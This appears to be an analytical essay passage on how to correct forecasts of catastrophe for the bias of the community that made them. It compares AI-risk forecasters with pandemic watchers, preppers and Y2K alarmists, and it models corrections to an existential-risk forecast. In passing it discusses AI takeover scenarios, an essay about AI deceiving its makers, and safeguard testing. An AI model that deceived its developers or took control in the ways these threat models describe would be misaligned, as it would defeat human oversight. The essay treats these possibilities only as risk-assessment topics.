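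Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, had two Harvard professors interview the main figures in the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, and officials could study their findings when a new swine flu appeared in 2009. Forecasters of AI catastrophe, by contrast, have mostly evaluated their own forecasts.

Other pandemic watchers sound much as they did before. In November 2026, Avian Flu Diary's *IJID Review Article* (2026) described the "near-inevitability of another pandemic crisis" and named the H5 bird flu viruses as the most obvious candidate. The blogger has reasons for this view. H5 bird flu now infects American dairy cattle, and Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reproduces a European count of 76 human H5 cases in the US between April 2024 and late November 2026. A Washington State dairy worker died on November 1. Gray (2026), in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic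 concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, reported experts' fears that bird flu and seasonal flu could combine into a virus that spreads between people. But WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) found no evidence of such spread in the first three of the autumn's cases and rated the risk to the general population as low. The blogger reports these low official ratings along with the alarming news.

People can reasonably stay just as worried about pandemics in general, because a quiet period barely changes a base rate drawn from centuries. Their worry about H5N1 should have fallen somewhat, unless new evidence offset the quiet years. Suppose that in 2005 someone thought the two camps of virologists Sandman described were equally likely to be right, and put the yearly chance of a severe H5N1 pandemic at one in 30 if the worried camp was right and one in 500 if the relaxed camp was. After 21 years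 without one, the odds that the worried camp is right are (29/30)²¹ to (499/500)²¹, or about 34:66, and the estimated yearly risk falls from about 1.8 percent to 1.3 percent. A professional forecaster quoted in *Bird Flu* reasoned this way, saying "if it was going to happen, it would have already happened". The spread to cattle is a reason to raise the estimate, but how much to raise it is a matter of judgment.

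Nobody appears to have published counts of active contributors to FluTrackers or the blogs before and after the H5N1 alarm faded, or interviewed those who stopped, so it is unknown whether the watchers lost members. Survivorship bias may therefore make them seem more persistent than they were. Persistence did have one clear benefit. Sanders kept her site open after H5N1 failed to spread, so she was still checking it on December 30, 2019.

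### What AI lacks

The pandemic calculation starts from a base rate, which AI catastrophe doesn't have. Nobody knows whether AI warnings have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the invented watchers, but if they did, half of the warnings would be true at a yearly base rate of 20 percent, and one in 250 at 0.1 percent. Serious people disagree by about that much, and there are no past AI catastrophes to show whose estimate is closer.

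The frequency of severe pandemics, though, is less certain than it seems. One pandemic like 1918's in 500 years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every 90 years to one every 20,000 years. People who prepare for the worst pandemics therefore rely on biology and judgment as well as history, just as people who worry about AI must rely on theory and on how current systems behave.

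Pandemic watchers also get feedback that AI forecasters mostly lack. A new virus either spreads between people or fades out, often within months, so a watcher who exaggerates will see many outbreaks fade. Warnings about smaller AI harms can provide some of this feedback, although the few well-known warnings tended to expect harm too soon. AI incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are becoming frequent enough to count. If someone kept a complete public list of these incidents and the warnings that preceded them, forecasters could learn their false-alarm rates for such incidents. They would still have to guess how often one leads to something much worse, just as Sandman could not say how often a virus like H5N1 becomes a pandemic.

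## Comparing with preppers and the Year 2000 warnings

Preppers store supplies and learn skills to survive a disaster without outside help. Pandemic watchers mostly stake time and reputation on a danger, but preppers also stake money and possessions, and a few move house. The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, shows how such people respond when the predicted date of a disaster passes quietly. It is hard to judge whether the Y2K warnings were wrong, though, because programmers had spent years trying to prevent the disaster.

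### Insuring and predicting

Mills (2018), in *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns*, interviewed 39 preppers in 18 American states, often staying with a family for three or four days. Nearly all of them expected any disaster to be temporary, though preppers have a reputation for being certain that civilization will soon collapse. Most had supplies for a few months at most, and only one married couple had a bunker. They worried about terrorism, war, disease, power failures, natural disasters and economic collapse, but thought no single one of these particularly likely. Ten called their supplies an insurance policy.

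Mills found his subjects through prepping websites, and people willing to host a sociologist for days may be less secretive and less extreme than other preppers. His study therefore can't show what share of American preppers, who number three to five million by estimates he cites, are certain of doom. *For Preppers, the Apocalypse Is Just Another Disaster*, an article in Sapiens by an anthropologist, did reach a similar conclusion to his from separate fieldwork. The fears themselves are also common. In a 2017 survey Mills cites, 36 percent of Americans said they were afraid of the electrical grid collapsing.

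Someone who prepares for many disasters makes few forecasts that can fail. Suppose a prepper worries about six unrelated threats and gives each a 0.5 percent chance per year. The chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78 percent, so her preparations make sense. But even if her estimates are right, a given decade has a 74 percent chance of passing without any of the six, so such a decade gives her little reason to stop preparing.

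The threats on such a list tend to follow the news. In 2014, 32 of the 39 preppers brought up Ebola and the Islamic State without being asked. A person who starts storing water because of a hurricane and continues because of Ebola has kept the same conclusion for a different reason. This is less suspicious in a prepper than in a forecaster, because the water is useful in either emergency.

### The Year 2000 forecasts

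Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Errors appeared well before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88".

Gary North, who published a financial newsletter, made some of the most extreme forecasts. In his 1998 *Y2K scenario*, he predicted bank runs in 1999 and a worldwide banking crash in 2000, and advised readers to leave any city of more than 25,000 people. In January 1999, he wrote that he worried more about Y2K than about nuclear war. According to Glasner's *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (2000), the software consultant Ed Yourdon expected a year of disruption followed by a decade of depression.

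Other computing specialists expected much less disruption. In 1999 Peter Norvig predicted that it would be "minimal to minor". Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, examined the systems of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University, which he took as a sample of small and medium-sized organizations. He thought the risks in Britain were minor. A University of Cambridge press release, *The Millennium Bug*, added that the typical small business owner, who was doing nothing about the bug, seemed to be acting rationally. In December, Government Executive (1999) reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations had helped to set up, expected many errors but only a moderate impact.

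A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, later suggested that some famous consultants had been so gloomy because clients called them in only when a project was in serious trouble. That experience would have led them to think that programmers can't fix things. If so, selection distorted the evidence these experts saw, though it may not have affected who became an expert.

The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence is poor.

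On January 1, 2000, hundreds of things went wrong, but none caused serious disruption. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. In the worst harm Thomas describes, which came to light later, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

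### What the forecasters said afterwards

Yourdon responded within hours in his *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of Y2K*. He credited the programmers, allowed that he and others might have exaggerated some of the dangers, and pointed out that many companies had switched their systems off for the night. He said Y2K "isn't over yet". By May he had written an essay admitting he had been wrong. He still defended his view of how large the problem had been, and said his mistake had been doubting that people would repair enough of it in time.

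He could have lowered his forecast before the date. One of his main worries was embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, pipelines and factory equipment. He had believed there would still be serious trouble even if the optimists' estimates of failures were ten times too high. But according to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 reduced the projected failure rate for these chips from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent, a fall of at least 2,000-fold.

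North was slower to concede. WORLD's *'Feeling a little let down'* reported that on January 3 he was still warning about supply chains. Four days later, in *On This Day Pre-Y2K*, North (2000) compared Y2K to a dam that cracked in the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake. Police told the residents below to leave, and men with bulldozers saved the dam. He wrote that programmers had done the same for the world's computers.

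The comparison is a good defence of taking precautions when nobody knows whether a repair will hold, but it defends North's forecast poorly because he had ruled out a repair. The Pre-Trib Research Center, a religious opponent, quotes him as writing that the problem "cannot possibly be fixed". The bank runs he expected in 1999 also never came, so part of his forecast had failed before the repairs faced their main test.

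Alarmists and the officials who had paid for the repairs both had an incentive to say that the repairs had worked. In February 2000 the director of the Cooperation Center said that the work of millions of people had "averted that crisis", according to USINFO (2000). Sceptics had the opposite incentive. The economist John Quiggin, for example, had argued in newspaper columns in 1998 and 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, and he later wrote one of the main studies concluding that it had been.

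### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000) with a parable about a medieval town that pays a fortune to rat preventers. No rats appear, and the town's leaders demand to know what they paid for.

One way to resolve this is to look at places that did little to prepare. Suppose someone thinks the bug was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The table uses invented percentages to show how much a quiet New Year in one country should change her mind.

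| Repairs in that country | Chance of a quiet New Year if the bug was dangerous | If it was harmless | Odds that it was dangerous, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 95% | 99% | 49:51 |
| Partial | 70% | 99% | 41:59 |
| Almost none | 20% | 99% | 17:83 |

The lack of major computer failures in the United States on January 1, 2000 is almost no evidence that the Y2K warnings were exaggerated, because the country had prepared. The same result in an unprepared country is much stronger evidence. The dispute over Y2K is largely about whether any country that relied on computers was unprepared.

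Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that several countries prepared little and had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and neither it nor Italy suffered noticeably. Many small firms in the English-speaking countries had not prepared either, and they apparently fixed problems as they arose. Quiggin concludes that repairs prevented some minor problems but that most of the money was wasted.

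He also thinks people could have known this in advance. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999 and 65 percent in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was that there would be none.

That was a reasonable best estimate, but if the expected number of failures in 1999 were three, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). An expected three in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000, which is still far from a collapse. But the calculation treats failures as independent, and the alarmists mainly feared that one failure would set off others.

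Defenders of the repairs reply that the supposedly unprepared countries had done more than outsiders realized. The Senate committee thought analysts had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999, when they could copy what others had learned. Many organizations also set their clocks back or ran equipment by hand. Thomas adds that new software tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few cents, and that suppliers' fixes helped customers everywhere. He cites figures that put 1999 Y2K spending per telephone line at about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. By that measure, Italy belongs in the middle row of the table.

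Quiggin answers that if latecomers could copy the solution so cheaply, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited, since somebody had to pay for the first tools. His more persuasive point is that less advanced countries relied more on old computers, where the bug should have been worst.

Poor reporting makes the comparison harder. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had described problems in many of them. But a government could hardly have hidden a long blackout or the collapse of its banks. The missing reports matter much more for judging whether the repairs were worth the money than for judging North's forecast.

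Engineers could test for the bug more directly by setting a computer's clock forward before repairing it. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. In a similar test, a Swedish nuclear reactor's computers shut it down. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and three of those had a fault. The bug was real and occasionally serious, but rare in Kraft's sample. These results, together with the few problems that night in countries that repaired little, make it very unlikely that civilization would have collapsed without the full $300 billion in spending, but they don't show that doing nothing would have been safe.

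### Money, possessions and fading alarm

The escalation of commitment that Barry Staw found among business students should be strongest where people have large sunk costs, meaning money they have spent and can't recover. Most preppers can eat the food they store, so they have little reason to cling to a forecast. Yourdon kept his tuna and rice after January 1, pointing out that snowstorms sometimes cut off the power in northern New Mexico. He regretted the purchase no more than he regretted buying fire insurance. People who followed North's more drastic advice, which according to Time was to quit their jobs and find a remote cabin, had much more to lose.

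Sellers have a financial stake in warnings. North charged $225 for two years of his newsletter. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, says that some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades and refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock. But sellers' profits can't explain most of the spending, because the buyers were paying for it. Quiggin puts more weight on the desire to avoid blame. A manager who spent too much on repairs could say that the repairs had worked, while one who spent too little risked a lawsuit if anything failed. Warnings can therefore lead to overspending even when nobody is greedy or especially afraid.

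Public alarm faded quickly. Glasner found that many of the doom websites had been abandoned by May 2000. The presenter of PBS's *Y2K*, which had played down the danger, received about 700 angry emails before the date, mostly from survivalists, and heard from none of the writers afterwards. Within months, governments ended programmes that they had planned to run for years.

But the writers may have gone silent without changing their minds. In January 1999 North said that if Y2K weren't around, he would worry about terrorism, which he had been writing about for years. Someone like that can give up a predicted date completely and stay just as alarmed. Asking former Y2K believers a year or two later what they feared would have shown how common this was.

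### How far the likeness goes

Like North's readers, some members of the AI-risk community have reorganized their lives around a danger. Most are trying to prevent the disaster, so their closest counterparts are the Y2K programmers and consultants, who could sincerely believe in the danger while earning a living from work on it. Few resemble the preppers Mills met, because stored food is no use against human extinction.

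People who work on AI risk also stand to lose different things from a prepper who has stored tinned food. A researcher who decides that the risk is small can take much of her technical skill to another job, but she may lose her grant. An organization that depends on donors who fear AI catastrophe would have trouble announcing that the fear was exaggerated. Anyone who publishes a forecast also risks being wrong about something specific. Publishing makes bias easier to detect too, because readers can compare successive forecasts, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's dates for AGI, while a prepper who prepares for any disaster never has to publish a revised prediction.

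Few people would pay for Y2K repairs or newsletters predicting disaster once the date had passed, so the business was bound to end. AI risk has no such date, and work on it can continue after a forecast year passes quietly, whether or not continuing is justified.

AI developers also can't set a clock forward to see what a superintelligence would do. The nearest equivalent is to test the same model with and without a safeguard and publish both results. If only the unprotected version causes harm, the people who called for the safeguard have evidence that they prevented harm. If neither version does, they should not claim credit for the absence of harm. Such tests can cover hacking or assistance with biological weapons, but they can't safely show an AI taking over the world, because the test would be safe only if the AI were unable to do it.

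## Correcting a forecast for the community it came from

An official deciding how much to spend on AI safety may receive a forecast from people who have spent their careers worrying about AI. She has no time to study who joins such groups, but she can make a rough correction in six steps:

1. Restate the forecast precisely.
2. Examine the argument for it, ignoring who made it.
3. Estimate how far selection has shifted the number.
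4. Check how the forecasters have revised their forecasts.
5. Look for biases in the opposite direction, including among people who disagree.
6. Report a range, with the assumption behind each end.

In the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's median forecast was a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That forecast is the example in this section.

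### Restating the forecast and examining the argument

The 20 percent forecast covers human extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not futures in which billions of people survive under AI control. One reader of the study, whose views were otherwise close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Shortening the forecast to "a 20 percent chance that AI goes badly" therefore changes its meaning.

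Professional forecasters make this mistake too. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel reported the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 without saying that the question had asked which of several scenarios would match reality best. After a reader complained, one of the organizers promised to add that qualification.

Listing an argument's premises makes it easier to examine. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI-risk debates from Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies each side's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Moral premises, such as how much future generations matter, affect what people should do but not how likely a catastrophe is. The two groups in the 2023 study differed mainly on four other questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for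 an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

The official can estimate the probability of each step herself. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance that such AI arrives in time, 30 percent that it has dangerous goals, 50 percent that it could kill everyone and 40 percent that society fails to stop it, each assuming the earlier steps. Multiplying these gives 4.8 percent. She didn't adopt anyone else's total, so she shouldn't subtract a selection shift from hers, although selection may still have affected what she read.

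Nate Soares has argued that estimates built up in stages are biased, and that AI could cause disaster by many separate routes. Nuño Sempere was uneasy about accepting this completely, and suggested giving some weight to Soares's objection and some to the possibility that a disaster requires several things to go wrong.

Katja Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. For example, they might assume that a feedback loop is arbitrarily strong, or that a regulation is worthless because it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. She added that this might well be unfair to them, but the official can also check the forecast for this error.

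### Estimating the selection shift

If the most worried tenth of a population joins a community, the group's average log-odds exceed the population's by 1.755 when temperament alone determines who joins, and by about 0.88 when the correlation is 0.5. Both figures assume that temperament has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. To correct a forecast of 20 percent, the official subtracts one of these shifts from its log-odds of −1.386. For the sceptics she adds the shift, assuming that they come from the least worried tenth.

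| Correction | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| 0.88 | 9.4% | 0.29% |
| 1.755 | 4.1% | 0.69% |

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that experienced bidders at an auction can avoid the winner's curse without talking to one another, by allowing for it in their bids. The official can likewise allow for the fact that worried people are more likely to forecast catastrophe, without interviewing any of them.

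Neither correction brings the concerned group's forecast close to 0.12 percent. That would take a shift of 5.34, so temperament would have to vary about three times as much as the calculation assumes (5.34/1.755). That is twice as much as all opinion, whatever its cause, varied among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. If the standard deviation for temperament were about 1.5, correcting both groups in full would bring their forecasts together at 1.7 percent. But temperament would then have to explain almost all the disagreement in that survey, leaving almost none to be explained by knowledge or careless answers.

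The calculation also doesn't fit this study perfectly, because the organizers picked both groups for their disagreement. Choosing people by their forecasts selects for everything that makes a forecast extreme, including mistakes, so the right correction could be larger than either of these. One check is to apply the same two shifts to people recruited in another way. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a median of 3 percent, which the shifts reduce to 1.3 and 0.5 percent. Extinction is a slightly narrower event than the one in this study, but the choice of sample evidently matters at least as much as the correction.

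### Revisions, opposite biases and the range

The concerned group revised its median once, from 25 to 20 percent. A downward revision does not suggest commitment bias, but one revision by 11 people is too little evidence to rule it out. The official therefore has no reason to add a further discount.

But she should treat the 11 forecasts as fewer than 11 independent opinions. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thought this was probably because participants trusted their peers' reasoning rather than because they wanted to fit in.

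The two groups may also have differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Either trait could affect a forecast, and nobody knows which trait makes forecasts of catastrophe more accurate.

Much of the gap probably comes from different starting points. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same initial assumptions can't keep disagreeing once they all know one another's estimates and know that everyone is rational. The study's participants still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion, likely in part because the sceptics began by assuming that the world changes slowly. The official can't use a selection shift to determine whether they were right to assume this.

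Her report should therefore give two ranges: 4 to 9 percent if the concerned group's starting point is roughly right, and 0.3 to 0.7 percent if the sceptics' is. If she has no opinion on which is right, her range is 0.3 to 9 percent, and she should explain that most of its width comes from the disagreement about how the world works.

These figures also date from May 2023, and correcting them for bias does not account for what has been learned since. Suppose she judges that this new evidence, taken as a whole, is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Doubling the odds raises her two ranges to about 8 to 17 percent and 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

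### How a correction goes wrong

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. If a tobacco company publishes a proof in geometry, its motives are irrelevant because anyone can check the proof, but they matter a great deal if it publishes an unexplained estimate of how many smokers will get cancer. Likewise, the official may discount a number that rests on a forecaster's judgment, but she can't reject an argument about how neural networks acquire goals just because its author belongs to a worried community.

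Sceptics' arguments deserve the same treatment. The philosophers Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) examine popular arguments against taking existential risk seriously, including the complaint that the subject distracts from present harms. That may be a good reason to spend money differently, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

A second mistake is discounting twice. Many forecasters have already corrected their numbers. In the August 2026 update, for example, Eli Lifland gave later dates than his model did, to allow for mistakes he had not found. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60. A reader who adjusts the published forecast again for unknown errors in the model counts those errors twice. Readers can easily avoid this by asking forecasters what they have already allowed for.

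Corrections also go wrong when they apply only to the worried side. AI companies profit if investors believe AI will soon be very powerful and regulators believe it will be safe. This would tend to raise their forecasts of capability and lower their forecasts of harm, although critics such as Paris Marx think even talk of extinction helps to sell the products. Nick Clegg, one of the sceptics Chomanski and Prunkl mention, was a senior executive at Meta. Academics who study other harms of AI compete with extinction researchers for attention and grants. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but if the official counts a safety researcher's salary as a source of bias, they should count Clegg's too.

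Averaging the two sides' forecasts does not give a neutral estimate. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 percent, so an official could choose the method that supported the larger or smaller budget they wanted. Averaging cancels errors only if they are about equally large and in opposite directions, and here the organizers' choice of participants determined how far apart the two groups were.

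### Deferring at a discount

In a 2023 discussion of Sempere's doubts, an employee of 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, described a common way of using other people's forecasts. The employee found the arguments of people who knew a lot about AI fairly persuasive, but lowered their high estimates because of worries like Sempere's and ended up near 5 percent. They called this "defer at a discount" and said it probably gives people in the San Francisco Bay Area an incentive to state more and more extreme probabilities.

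A forecaster who believes 20 percent, and knows that listeners will subtract 0.88 in log-odds, has to say 38 percent to leave them at 20 percent. If listeners notice the inflation and subtract 1.755 instead, he has to say 59 percent. An honest colleague who still says 20 percent then persuades them of only 4.1 percent, and each further increase in the discount would lower that figure.

Another participant accepted that the incentive could exist but did not see people acting on it. That is plausible, because most forecasters also want their peers to respect them. Still, the incentive is strongest for forecasts of extinction, which nobody can score. The official can weaken the incentive by relying on arguments more than on totals, and by asking for near-term forecasts based on the same reasoning. Someone who exaggerates the risk by 2100 must then either exaggerate the forecast for next year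 too, and lose points when the year ends, or explain why the two forecasts don't match.

In the same discussion, one reader suspected that people say 5 percent when they mean "can't rule it out", and asked why they had not chosen one in a thousand. If the reader is right, applying the two selection shifts to 5 percent produces figures, 2.1 and 0.9 percent, that look more precise than the original estimate was. It would also discount the 80,000 Hours employee's estimate twice.

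### What the remedies have achieved

Public bets can settle who was right about a narrow question. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked their reputations on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano gave an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky 16 percent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested that people who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold (0.16/0.08), and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did (0.92/0.84). Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

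Taken literally, this rule would have strange results. If one man put the risk of catastrophe at 99 percent and the other at 10, someone who had weighted their views equally would go from 54.5 to 69 percent because AI had solved some competition problems. After a reader objected, Christiano agreed that a doubling was unreasonable as advice, because neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad. The result also revealed little about AI's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved.

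Christiano and Yudkowsky could not find a clean bet on their larger disagreement. Christiano offered odds of 25 percent on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045, driven by automation. But he admitted that Yudkowsky, who expects disaster before such growth, could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Bets are therefore nearly useless for forecasts of extinction, though they are useful for forecasts of capability.

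Dated updates have achieved more. The AI Futures Project's regular posts let outsiders see its forecasters revise their forecasts in both directions, as Kokotajlo and colleagues had promised they would, and notice when they revise them late. The posts do not remove bias from the forecasts. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and became slightly more confident. Yet he had guessed the parameters for all three, so the agreement may partly reflect what he already expected. Lifland also saw the simplest model's output before choosing some of his parameters.

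Registering forecasts in advance prevents people from rewriting them later, but someone still has to choose the questions. Epoch AI described the AI 2025 survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which AI that automates research leads to a surge in capabilities. Forecasters who disagree with that view might ask other questions, such as how many firms replace staff with AI, so sceptics should write some of the questions.

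Mixed panels have made it harder for superforecasters and specialists to dismiss each other as incompetent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk.

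In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study or write a paper together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most thought the work was harder than usual but of high quality. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, and one remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Survivorship bias probably makes these results look too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

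The method has worked similarly on AI. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, met Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams agreed that AI would probably soon master most existing benchmarks, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

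Opponents can agree and still be wrong. Both teams also thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029, but within a year the forecasters at the AI Futures Project had moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

Paying for criticism addresses Sempere's complaint that few people look for reassuring arguments. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and under the rules in *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, judges were to reward considerations that changed their beliefs. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Six won a total of $225,000, and at least four of these argued for later dates or less alarm, including one that put the chance of AI deceiving its makers by default below 1 percent. A separate $75,000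 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its worldview.

Few funders pay so much to critics of their views. But the judges did not endorse every conclusion, and Schukraft gave no figures for how far their estimates moved. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, so its best critic had come to depend on its funding. Such a contest would be more informative if outside judges recorded their estimates before and after reading the entries.

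Smaller payments have had a clearer effect. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project pays $100 to people who find an error and at least $250 to people who change its mind on an important forecast. In 2025 it paid $500 to a critic writing as "titotal," who had found several faults in its timelines model, including a misleading graph. Lifland first replied that the criticisms would not significantly move the group's median date. He later added that they might, and the corrections helped push his own forecast back.

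### Deciding what to do

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the corrected probability, the burden the precaution imposes, and how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 units. A rule that makes AI companies report incidents imposes a burden of 0.05 units and cuts the risk by a twentieth, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1 percent (0.05/50). A long moratorium on new AI systems imposes a burden of 10 units, partly because it delays medicines, and halves the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2 percent (10/500).

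With these invented figures, even the sceptics' uncorrected 0.12 percent justifies the reporting rule, so the official can adopt it without settling whose forecast is biased. The moratorium is justified at 4 to 9 percent but not at 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so the official has to decide whose starting point is better. Correcting a forecast is most worth the effort when the decision changes within the range of estimates.

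Actual sceptics often reason this way. Many of those in the 2023 study considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI control of critical systems, even though the two groups disagreed wildly about the long-term future.

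A lower estimate can also change which precautions look best. Sempere did not think the gap between his 10 percent chance of doom and much higher figures mattered much in practice, but his lower estimate did make him somewhat keener on measures such as bunkers, which would also help in disasters unrelated to AI.
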